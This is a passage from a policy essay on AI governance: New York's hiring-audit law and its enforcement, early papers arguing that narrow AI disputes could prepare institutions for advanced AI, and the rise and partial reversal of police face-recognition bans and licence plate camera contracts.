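Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.80. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have withheld bad results, which they could do by dropping the tool or giving it less weight so that the law no longer applied. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

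The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed staff, read the department's procedures and called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. According to DLA Piper, operators misrouted 75% of the calls, so those complaints never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told a caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

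The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditors' independence, the data they used and the way employers posted the results. City inspectors had a formal workbook for these reviews and access to help from the city's technology office, but they generally used neither.

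The department had taken the companies' names from publications by the American Civil Liberties Union and by Cornell University, where Wright worked. All 32 companies had posted something, so neither review covered employers that had posted nothing, where serious violations seem more likely.

The department replied that it lacked the resources for more than complaint-driven enforcement and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Its point about resources is fair, but its lack of evidence means little because it had barely looked and candidates seldom know enough to complain. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better training, proper tracking of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy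 that helps employers with such audits, which gives them a commercial reason to predict stricter enforcement, but they also report what the department declined to do.

### The defence of a disclosure law

These laws are easier to defend than their compliance figures suggest. The comptroller's staff could find 17 problems because employers had posted documents. Before Local Law 144, outsiders usually had nothing to check. Even an incomplete set of audits lets researchers compare methods and find mistakes.

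Leaving out a minimum ratio is also defensible. With a pass mark of 0.80, an employer might adjust its scores until each group passed and then stop asking whether the tool measured anything relevant to the job. The city could reasonably require the statistic and leave the consequences to federal law. Under the approach federal agencies long followed, once a worker pointed to a large statistical disparity, the employer had to show that its method served a legitimate business purpose. A published ratio of 0.70 would help a worker begin such a case, so employers also have a reason to avoid publishing one.

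That defence became somewhat weaker in 2026. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that in June the US Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines on unintentional discrimination were unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines. The city's publication requirement does not depend on federal guidelines, because the council never wrote the four-fifths figure into its law. But a bad ratio helps a rejected candidate less if federal agencies no longer treat it as a reason to act.

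### What a regulator of frontier models could use

By the end of 2025 these disputes had produced three working tools: the scored impact assessment, the published bias audit and the public register. Some would suit general-purpose models better than others.

The bias audit would be the hardest to transfer to general-purpose models. Calculating an impact ratio requires a definite decision, a pool of people and a count of who succeeded. Hiring has all three, but a model that both writes software and answers medical questions has no single selection rate. An impact assessment is more flexible because officials can change the questions, as Canada's have done repeatedly. But many of Canada's questions concern the decision that a system will support, and the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of the decisions its customers will use it for.

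A register should be easier to compile for frontier models than for New York's software. Only a handful of well-known companies build such models, whereas thousands of employers can each decide privately that the hiring law does not apply to them. Regulators would still have trouble getting access to the models. New York's task force could not examine systems that the city itself was using, partly because of vendors' trade secrets, and AI developers have at least as much to protect. A frontier law should therefore give the regulator an explicit right to information, which Local Law 49 did not provide.

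New York has recently done more about the other obvious need, staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given more money and people to the department that enforces Local Law 144, which also has a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC and has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. In October 2026 Levine appeared at a council hearing on AI where Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, warned that humanity could lose control of AI systems, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Levine planned to enforce existing laws against technology companies. The department, which had struggled to check 32 bias audits, was by then part of a public argument about frontier AI. But little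 of the credit belongs to Local Law 144, since the new money came from a new mayor and the commissioner came from a federal agency.

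## 2018 to 2021: the case for treating narrow disputes as preparation, and the case against

Between 2018 and 2021, a few researchers suggested in four papers and a long blog post that the work of New York's task force and the diplomats in Geneva might help prepare for far more capable AI, although neither group had set out to do this. Most of the researchers were at institutes that study advanced AI or threats to human survival. They were writing before New York's hiring law took effect and before governments had written rules for frontier models. With little experience to go on, they argued from analogy and from the history of older technologies.

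### A quarrel over priorities

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, divided AI experts into "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who cared more about AI that might one day transform civilisation. The researcher Kate Crawford, a presentist, called the fear of superintelligent machines a distraction from existing discrimination. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Many futurists reasoned that future people matter as much as people alive today and could greatly outnumber them, so present harms looked small beside a risk to civilisation. Baum found it ironic that a belief in human equality led one side to fight racial bias and the other to neglect it.

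Baum wanted the factions to stop debating which problem was bigger and work on things that would help with both, including government policy. Disputes over driverless cars and armed robots had already led some legal scholars to learn how AI works. New rules would create government jobs for people with technical training, and institutions founded for near-term problems could still be useful when harder ones arrived. Attitudes might last too, so that if AI researchers came to see the social effects of their work as part of their job, they would turn to the dangers of advanced AI once they were close.

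This modest argument has the advantage that nobody has to win the narrow dispute, because scholars can learn from a failed bill as well as from a law. Its weak point is recruitment. Baum admitted that companies pay AI experts very well, but hoped that a sense of duty would bring some of them into government. New York's later experience suggests that a rule can create a need for expertise without supplying it. The city's inspectors missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found in the same bias audits.

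Baum also wanted some policies to be general enough to survive changes in technology, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". A rule that general would last, but a regulator would struggle to apply it, much as New York's task force struggled with a broad definition.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, likewise called the divide a mistake. They told people worried about the long term that today's policies and collaborations "could significantly affect long-term outcomes", and told people worried about the short term that they could benefit from the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. The first claim is surely true, but the effects could be good or bad, just as an early red ball in the urn model shifts the final mix as much as an early blue one.

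Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the picture of two camps that such proposals assumed. They found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" to mix up four separate matters, each of them a question of degree:

- Capabilities: whether to study today's AI or much more advanced systems.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects or effects far into the future.
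- Certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study harms of every size or mainly very large ones.

Police face recognition, for example, uses today's technology but might change what people expect of privacy for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worked mostly on such questions, and thought that talk of two camps had led others to neglect them and to misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon.

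The four distinctions also help show where preparation could fail. Advanced AI is more capable than hiring software, and moving from one to the other often also means moving from common, well-understood harms to ones that may be rare, speculative and enormous. Methods built for common harms may not work for rare ones. A bias audit depends on counting cases, and New York's department mostly waits for complaints. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. The probability of ten years without one is 0.999^10, or about 99%. A regulator that waited for complaints during those ten years would almost certainly hear nothing, and would still not know whether the annual risk was one in a thousand or zero.

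### Autonomous weapons as a dry run

The Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned against autonomous weapons since its 2015 open letter, had a more specific argument and a stake in it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, had the impression that many people in effective altruism thought the issue was unimportant. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on risks from advanced AI.) *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) was an attempt to change their minds. By then the UN talks had produced eleven principles but no treaty.

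Two of Aguirre's reasons concerned the weapons themselves. Swarms of cheap armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction, and machines that react to one another faster than people can intervene could start or widen a war by accident. These would be reasons for a treaty even if it did nothing for the governance of other AI. The remaining reason was that governing autonomous weapons would be a "dry-run" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The argument goes roughly like this:

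1. Governing AGI safely will probably require rival states, and their armed forces, to cooperate.
2. The methods and institutions for such cooperation are unlikely to appear quickly or from nowhere.
3. Bodies that work on civilian AI, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tend to avoid military questions, so they cannot provide the practice.
4. Autonomous weapons pose many of the same problems as AGI, so experience with the weapons would help with AGI.
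5. Autonomous weapons offer military powers the easiest opportunity for a successful agreement, because the weapons are unpopular and have no strong interest groups behind them.
6. People who worry about AGI should therefore support an agreement on autonomous weapons.

Aguirre listed seven parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. Rivals have reason to race for both, and the race is dangerous. Armed forces and national governments are bound to be involved with weapons and might be involved with AGI. Both technologies are likely to involve secrecy and information that is dangerous to share. Both raise hard questions of responsibility, and both could behave unpredictably or escape human control. Finally, early versions of both are dangerous because they work badly, and later versions because they work well. An early armed drone might mistake a school bus for an army truck, whereas a later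 one might reliably kill everyone on a dictator's list.

The parallel between the races is probably the most useful, because in each case a state that holds back needs some assurance that its rivals are holding back too. The parallel about control is looser. Aguirre noted that a commander wants a weapon to behave predictably, but an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. One reader replied that anyone trying to make AGI safe while facing an active adversary had probably lost already, so solving the weapons problem would help little. Similar problems can also need different remedies. Inspectors under a weapons treaty might examine drones and their software, while those under an AGI agreement would more likely examine data centres and training records.

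Aguirre cited a European poll in which 73% of people supported a treaty against autonomous weapons as evidence that the weapons were unpopular. He acknowledged that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned the poll and that most people probably knew little about the subject. AI researchers voting on a list of proposed principles had also ranked the one against an arms race in autonomous weapons first. But public opinion was a poor guide to what armed forces would accept. By 2020 several military powers had resisted a treaty at the UN for six years, which casts doubt on the idea that a treaty would be an easy win.

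### An easy agreement or a useful one

Kyle Bogosian, a former artillery soldier, had argued against the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2017, while starting work on a research proposal for the US Army's research office. Commenting on Aguirre's post, he objected that agreements on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity would surely be easier to reach, because arms companies could lobby for autonomous weapons and governments would want them for national security. Aguirre answered that agreements that really were easier might have little value. He said hardly anyone cared about a treaty on internet connectivity, and the point was to show that states could agree about something that mattered to their armed forces.

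That answer makes sense, but it weakens the claim about an easy win. Armed forces most readily give up weapons they don't need, as they did with blinding lasers, and such an agreement shows little about how they would treat AGI, which they would probably want badly. They would learn more from negotiating over weapons they do need, but they would also be more likely to refuse. The dry run is therefore most useful for weapons of middling importance. Aguirre suggested starting with small drones that hunt people, which seemed to offer major powers little advantage, and leaving most missile defences unrestricted. A treaty with those limits is more likely to be agreed, but it is a less realistic dry run for AGI.

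Researchers who share Aguirre's worries have since become less hopeful about a ban. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that machine learning already lets such weapons replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. In a presentation of the paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that it would be best if nobody had ever developed killer robots, but that the robots are "too useful to get buy-in" for a ban. They think the weapons that states ban tend to be inhumane and not very effective, so they propose limits on use, development and autonomy instead. Bogosian made a similar point in 2017, that arms control seems to work only when the weapons are not vital to national security, but it is more persuasive from people who would have liked a ban.

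Bogosian also thought that a ban would give governments the wrong practice, because the aim for AGI should be safe and responsible development, and prohibiting a technology doesn't teach anyone to develop it safely. In the 2017 post, Bogosian had argued that armed forces were a good place to test AI because ethics panels and international watchdogs would monitor them, and that other industries could copy the resulting safety standards. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems.

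Bogosian was referring to skill in engineering and testing, while Aguirre meant the ability of rival states to decide together what they will leave to machines and to enforce that decision. Governments would need both to govern AGI. A treaty with inspectors and technical standards might develop both, but a prohibition without them would provide little more than a precedent for agreement.

They also disagreed about the best historical comparison. When Bogosian asked whether anyone had learned much about coordinating on AGI from the landmine treaty, Aguirre preferred the Biological Weapons Convention, from which governments had learned something about managing a dangerous technology. The convention is weak support for a hopeful argument, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. AI negotiators could learn from that history, but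 mainly about what to avoid.

Another reader, who questioned whether AGI would be a military matter, saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come out of work on science and engineering or on profitable services. The reader doubted that treaties about warfare would be the right tool in that case. Aguirre conceded that if the private sector developed AGI and governments played a minor role, work on weapons would matter less as a precedent and work at bodies like the OECD would matter more. Since nobody knew which would happen, it was sensible to plan for both. Private companies have since built the leading frontier models, so the argument for weapons work as a precedent is now much weaker. It could regain some force if governments took control of the technology or began to bargain with one another over it.

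### What a bad rule could cost

Some readers feared that a treaty could be adopted and do no good. If it required human approval of each attack, an officer could comply by pressing "confirm" each time without understanding why the machine had picked its targets. AI companies might then expect later rules to be equally pointless and resist them. Campaigners would also lose credibility that some of them, including the Future of Life Institute, would need when they turned to AGI. The same coalition would carry over, but with less influence than it started with.

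Aguirre doubted that goodwill towards international agreements was limited and expected each agreement to make the next one easier. But Aguirre acknowledged that goodwill might run out, as a party's political capital can in a legislature. Neither side offered evidence on this point, although much of the disagreement depended on it.

Aguirre had counted the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as a success. A critic in the discussion thought it so unclear about property that it now obstructed the use of asteroids and the moon. One of the treaty's defenders blamed later governments for failing to update it. The critic disagreed, because anyone proposing a law can predict that it will be harder to abolish than to adopt. Pierson's account of political institutions supports the critic on that point. But the treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and confusion over asteroids may have been worth accepting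 for that. For AI, the lesson is probably to include a review date in an early rule, which would make it easier to change without giving up its benefits.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas were more concerned with researchers who disagreed about priorities than with rival states. They took the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from legal theory, where Cass Sunstein had used it to explain how judges with opposed philosophies decide cases together. A judge who cares most about liberty and one who cares most about welfare may both think a particular tenant should win. They can write a narrow ruling for the tenant and leave the philosophy out.

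In AI policy, each group would support a proposed measure if it served that group's own aims, and carry on arguing about everything else. For example, a civil rights group and a researcher who fears losing control of AI might both support a law that lets a regulator inspect AI models, without either having to persuade the other to share its concerns. The civil rights group would want the regulator to check for discrimination, and the researcher would want it to test for dangerous abilities.

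The expected benefits are practical. People can act before they settle disagreements that may never end, and they can pool expertise they might otherwise use against each other. Politicians hear a workable request rather than a quarrel among experts. Because nobody has to endorse a theory, everyone remains free to change their mind as AI develops.

Stix and Maas cited nanotechnology, recombinant DNA and missile defence as evidence that relations among experts affect policy. The nanotechnology case, which Baum had also used, closely resembles the dispute over AI. Most nanotechnology researchers wanted attention and funding to go to existing and near-term work rather than to the more transformative possibilities that interested a minority.

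Biologists were more united about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They paused some experiments in 1974, and at a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California they agreed on safety precautions that soon shaped the US government's guidelines. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, which made agreement easier. American scientists testified on both sides of a bitter public argument about missile defence in 1969. But arms control experts had spent years developing the idea that missile defences could make nuclear war more likely, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting those defences.

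Of these cases, missile defence gives the most reason to hope that work on narrow disputes carries over to larger ones, because experts had worked out an idea before governments were ready to use it. Asilomar is harder to interpret. The biologists agreed on laboratory safety partly by putting off the larger questions, and the agreement didn't oblige them to return to those. A coalition formed around bias audits could put off questions about advanced AI in the same way.

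Such agreements, which Stix and Maas presented as a stopgap, could be brittle. Supporters of the law on inspecting models, for example, might split as soon as the regulator could afford only one team of inspectors. They would have to decide whether the team should look for discrimination or for dangerous abilities, which is the argument they had set aside.

Stix and Maas warned that vague principles can hide disagreement, as the phrase "human–machine interaction" did in Geneva. The tenant's case is almost the reverse, because the judges leave out their reasons but everyone knows who won. One way to tell a real agreement from a vague one is to ask whether all its supporters would recognise the same act as a violation.

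Stix and Maas also worried that early ways of framing AI could become locked in, which is their most serious warning for anyone who hopes that narrow disputes are good preparation. A legislature that has spent years dealing with unfair decisions about individuals may come to think of AI as software that scores people. It will then tend to write laws about particular decisions, and such laws fit general-purpose models as badly as Canada's questionnaire does. Its experienced staff and tested methods would suit a different technology.

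### Which assumptions matter most

Aguirre's argument depends much more than the others on how the narrow dispute ends. The precedent requires some kind of agreement on weapons, and failure would also set a precedent, because states that had refused to limit small drones would have practice in refusing limits. Baum's argument still holds if a treaty fails, as long as the people who worked on it keep their knowledge and stay in the field. Stix and Maas's argument requires allies who can still work together afterwards, which a bitter defeat or a bad compromise could make harder.

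All the arguments also assume that there is enough time. The futurists Baum described thought advanced AI deserved attention even if it was decades or centuries away, which would leave plenty of time for norms to spread and treaties to come into force. But OpenAI released ChatGPT 22 months after Stix and Maas published their proposal. A short interval hurts treaties and professional norms most, because they take years to develop. Baum's hopes for expertise inside government depend less on a long interval, because experienced officials can move to a new office in weeks.

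The prospects for a coalition look mixed. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, is the kind of ally the bridging proposals describe. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously, but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence and AGI receive when highly capable models already need governing. An organisation with that view could support a law on frontier models, though probably not a campaign that presented the law as protection against superintelligence. Stix and Maas had roughly this situation in mind, where people might support the same measure for different reasons.

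The nearest problem did not always get the most attention. In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues thought that autonomous weapons were receiving little attention compared with AGI, even though their dangers depended on fewer assumptions about future technology. This counts against the fear that narrow disputes would crowd out concern about advanced AI. It does not prove that concern about advanced AI crowded out narrower problems, the main charge in a public quarrel in 2023, because attention to both could have grown at different speeds.

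If narrow disputes do build capacity for governing advanced AI, later events should bear out at least some of these predictions:

- Institutions: governments will give responsibility for frontier models to agencies or officials that already handle narrow uses of AI. New bodies that recruit mainly from AI companies and universities would count against this.
- Coalitions: groups from the disputes over weapons, face recognition and automated decisions will campaign for the same frontier laws as people who fear losing control of AI, and will remain allies when lawmakers make them choose between their demands. Separate or opposed campaigns would count against this.
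- Precedents: military powers will reach some agreement on autonomous weapons, and negotiators on advanced AI will reuse its terms or methods. Within countries, drafters of frontier laws will amend earlier AI laws or copy their clauses. Failed talks and laws written from scratch would count against this.
- Attention: interest in narrow and frontier risks will rise together, as Baum expected in writing that "a rising tide lifts all boats", and people whom the narrow disputes drew into AI policy will take up frontier risks. If legislators instead drop one subject whenever they take up the other, the fear of crowding out will look better founded.

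## 2019 to 2026: cities ban police face recognition, some reverse, and campaigns turn to other surveillance

City councils settled the dispute over police face recognition quickly, at least in law. San Francisco banned it in May 2019, and by the end of 2021 about two dozen American cities, counties and states had restricted it. In 2022 Virginia and New Orleans let their police use it again. In 2025 and 2026 many more local governments turned against licence plate cameras. By then some campaigners had spent years drafting laws and persuading councillors, so this dispute is a good place to look for a coalition that moves from one technology to the next.

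### How a face search works

Searching a police database for a face is harder than unlocking a phone, which only requires comparing one face with one stored image. Police software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and is designed to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person. It then compares the list for a "probe image", such as a still from a shop's camera, with the lists for the photographs in the database. In a Washington Post investigation of police records, MacMillan (2024) explained that the software may return dozens of candidates, and a person then has to pick one.

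Even very good face recognition software makes mistakes when the database is large. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A search through 10 million photographs would return an average of ten strangers, and if the culprit's picture isn't in the database, everyone it returns is innocent. Live face recognition repeats the search for everyone who passes a camera, usually against a short watch list.

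The best-known evidence of bias came from a simpler task. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled the skin type of each person. The programs had these error rates:

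| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the sample but at least 61% of the errors. A buyer who saw only the overall figures might have thought the programs worked fairly well for everyone. Poor photographs do not fully explain the gap. The South African pictures had consistent lighting and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people, yet all of Microsoft's errors on them involved darker-skinned women.

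However, none of these programs identified anyone. Software that mistakes a woman for a man might still match two pictures of her correctly, and Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work. A federal study in 2019 found that face recognition was less accurate for people of colour, so the concern about policing did not depend on *Gender Shades* alone.

### Two kinds of law in one ordinance

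San Francisco's face recognition law grew out of an error by a licence plate camera, which wrongly flagged Denise Green's car as stolen in 2009. Six officers forced Green to kneel at gunpoint, and the city paid about $500,000 to settle the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *San Francisco Bans City Use of Facial-Recognition Tech Tools* (2019). The racial justice group Color of Change cited the incident in support of the bill, according to Biometric Update's *Oakland considers banning public facial recognition use*.

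The city's Board of Supervisors passed the ordinance by 8 votes to 1. It combined an outright ban on one technology with an approval process for all the others. Supervisor Aaron Peskin's fact sheet, *Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance & Facial Recognition Ban*, describes both parts of the bill. No city department could obtain or use face recognition. For any other surveillance technology, a department had to go through several steps:

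1. It describes the technology, its cost and its likely effect on civil rights in an impact report.
2. It drafts a policy on who may use the technology, for what purposes, and how long the data will be kept.
3. The board approves the policy only if the benefits outweigh the costs, civil liberties are safe, and no group suffers a disparate impact.
4. The department reports every year on its use of the technology, including any data sharing, complaints and violations, and the city controller audits its compliance.

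The process also covered equipment that departments already had, which they would have to stop using if the board refused to approve it. New York's task force never had comparable power over automated decisions.

A ban is simpler to write, and its supporters did not want to give the police a chance to earn approval. The digital rights group EFF argued that even accurate software would put whole communities in a "perpetual line-up" as they went to worship or to protests.

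More than two dozen groups backed the ordinance, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. They included organisations for immigrants, homeless people and transgender people, the local Democratic Socialists, and the Tenth Amendment Center, which wants to limit federal power. These groups seem very unlikely to agree on a theory of government, so their alliance around a very specific demand is close to the incompletely theorized agreements that Stix and Maas recommended.

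Some campaigners also directly reused their expertise in several places, though within one dispute and mostly within one region. The student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress reported that Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, had helped draft similar ordinances for Oakland, Berkeley, Davis, Palo Alto, Santa Clara and the region's rail system.

### The bans spread, then stop

Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, soon followed San Francisco. Boston's council voted for a ban in June 2020. In September Portland, Oregon, went further and also barred private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public.

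The protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 strongly influenced when cities adopted bans. Austin adopted its ban the next month, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds. Local groups had discussed such reforms for years, and the protests suddenly produced enough votes to pass them.

About 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020, and five more municipalities passed them in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. None did so in 2022 or the first half of 2023. Other counts differ slightly because they include states, or laws that restrict the technology without banning it. In 2024, a trade group counted 21 cities or counties plus Vermont.

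The sequence looks like Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which a dramatic event prompts a burst of action and interest then fades. But it would look much the same if the most willing cities had acted first and left few others to persuade. The bans stopped spreading before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so general-purpose chatbots cannot have distracted councils from them.

### Virginia and New Orleans change their minds

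Virginia's legislators banned local police from using face recognition in 2021, after officers in Norfolk and Virginia Beach used Clearview AI's software without the knowledge of city leaders, as CPO Magazine reports. A year later, the legislators replaced the ban with rules that let police use face recognition from July 2022 if the software had reached 98% accuracy in a test by NIST, the federal standards agency, with little variation between demographic groups. Police could not use it for live surveillance or treat a match as sufficient grounds for a warrant, and misuse could be a misdemeanour. Police agencies also had to publish yearly reports.

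Vendors had contributed little to the original ban. In 2022 their lobbyists came prepared, according to a state senator cited in *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (Insurance Journal, 2022). Lashrecse Aird, the former delegate behind the ban, thought the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country. This is the pattern Page described, in which one side's success mobilizes the other.

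Virginia's second law may nevertheless have built more governance capacity than its first, which was only a ban. The second law gave officials an accuracy standard, a penalty and regular information. The standard is open to criticism because software that does well in a federal test may do worse on a dark street. Washington State requires agencies to test the software in the conditions where they will use it.

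In New Orleans, Councilman Jason Williams and a local group called Eye on Surveillance drafted an ordinance with approval and reporting rules for the city's whole surveillance system. The council removed those rules but kept bans on four technologies, including face recognition, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020). Six of the seven council members voted for the reduced ordinance in December 2020. A month earlier, The Lens had revealed that detectives were getting face searches through the state police and the FBI, though the city had denied using the technology for years. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, claimed he had not known about the searches.

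Reported homicides in New Orleans were then 67% higher over two years than in the previous two, and Ferguson asked the council to lift the ban. The privacy group EPIC (2022) reported that a national coalition led by Fight for the Future urged council members to keep it. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let officers request face searches in investigations of violent crime, with a superior's permission. Metz reports in *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure* that three members tried and failed to require court approval and monthly reports, but weeks later won a requirement for quarterly reports without court approval.

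Those reports showed that the police ran 13 searches between October 2022 and July 2023. The searches produced five possible identities, two of which reviewers judged to be bad matches, and no arrests. Thirteen searches are too few to measure how useful the technology is, but they suggest that the council had expected too much of it as a response to homicide.

### The case for letting the police use it

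The police could cite real cases, many of which appear in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), an article by the Security Industry Association, a trade group whose members sell the software. Sergeant David Barnes told the New Orleans council about a suspected serial rapist whose picture detectives had during the ban. They identified the man much later from DNA, after another abduction and rape. Before Virginia's ban, an eyewitness there accused a man of taking part in a gang assault, but a face search and further checks established that he had been in jail elsewhere at the time.

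Ferguson compared a match to a tip from someone who recognises a photograph on the news. Callers had sometimes named people unconnected to the crime, and officers still had to find other evidence. The comparison is fair because a ban sends detectives back to witnesses and other imperfect methods. But people may trust a computer more than a caller, and the software's mistakes are on a larger scale because it searches millions of people with no connection to the case.

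By 2022 the leading programs also performed much better in federal tests, with little difference between racial groups. This weakened the case of campaigners who had relied mainly on error rates, just as better sensors would undermine the claim that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. But the General Services Administration, which oversees federal contractors, reported that year that major tools disproportionately failed to match African Americans in its own tests.

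Both sides have argued largely from individual cases. Vendors cite selected successes, and critics cite wrongful arrests. MacMillan counted at least seven such arrests in 2024, six of them of Black people. Nobody can calculate rates of success or wrongful arrest, because investigators rarely mention face searches in their reports and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about them.

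### How the police worked around the bans

A city's ban does not apply to police departments in other towns. After San Francisco's ban, the city's officers asked outside agencies for at least five face searches, and none produced a match. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests broke the ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city.

Austin's council had tried to prevent this by forbidding city staff to use information obtained from face recognition. Austin officers still received results from at least 13 searches, mostly through one officer in the suburb of Leander, whose name detectives shared as someone who could help. In Pittsburgh, a councillor had warned colleagues that their ban was "window dressing" because the city's police could use the state's system.

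San Francisco's violations came to light largely because the approval process that accompanied the ban required police to report each year how they had used surveillance technology, and they disclosed the five searches in that report. In Austin, reporters had to rely on records requests and anonymous sources. A ban therefore seems to work better alongside an oversight ordinance, even though the ordinance looks like the weaker measure.

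The problem was more serious in New Orleans. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, runs Project NOLA, a non-profit that collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property. He added live face recognition in 2022, and about 200 cameras can now look for roughly 250 people on the group's lists, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Police officers received the alerts on their phones. As Lartey (2025) points out in *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*, the city wrote its 2022 rules on the assumption that police would do the searching themselves, but the private network had contributed to dozens of arrests.

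New Orleans Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025 because they might be unlawful. A proposal to authorise the arrangement failed to advance in the city council. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, describes emails from November 2025 in which officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA to find suspects. When the researcher who had obtained the emails complained, the department replied that such requests did not count as "use" of the technology. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the programme, and acknowledges having no proof that it continued after November.

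Lagarde thinks a private camera network is more accountable than a public one because its hosts can unplug their cameras. But the people who walk past the cameras cannot unplug them or vote Lagarde out.

### From faces to licence plates

Licence plate cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plate and records the make, model and colour. The market leader, Flock Safety of Atlanta, had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies by early 2026. Its customers can search one another's data, so an officer may be able to follow a car far beyond the city limits. Police credit the cameras with recovering stolen vehicles and helping to find the body of the suspect in the Brown University shooting in December 2025.

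Opposition grew with President Trump's immigration crackdown. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that officials in several cities found they were sharing data more widely than they had realised. Santa Cruz's data had gone into a national network, although California law forbids sharing it with agencies outside the state. Flock's chief executive denied that the company had federal contracts, then acknowledged pilot programmes with two federal agencies. The company says that each customer controls its own sharing, that the pilots have ended, and that new filters block some immigration searches.

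Police in Flagstaff, Arizona, tried to keep their cameras by sharing data with only two local agencies and storing it for 14 days instead of 30. These safeguards were sensible, but residents had already lost trust in the vendor, and the council cancelled the contract.

EFF (2025) counted at least 23 jurisdictions that ended or rejected Flock programmes in 2025. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm that is suing two cities over the cameras, listed 284 local governments that cancelled or did not renew contracts with Flock or other providers between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. More than 80 of the entries date from September and October 2026. The list covers counties as well as cities, and it includes contracts that councils stopped funding and plans that officials dropped before installing anything. It excludes governments that only paused their cameras or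 changed supplier. Newburgh, New York, appears twice, so the true total is slightly lower.

Some governments made these decisions for reasons other than privacy, such as saving money. In Texas, the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding the technology. Runnels (2026) reports in *At least 900 Flock cameras have been unplugged in Texas* that at least 900 cameras there had been shut off by late September and that 14 cities and counties had dropped their contracts. Two Florida cities cancelled theirs after the state banned the cameras from its roadsides.

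In Richmond, Virginia, the mayor's reason was that the cameras had become "less useful" because other local governments had stopped using them. The lock-in that Arthur described can evidently work in reverse, and a network that looked permanent can shrink quickly once enough members leave.

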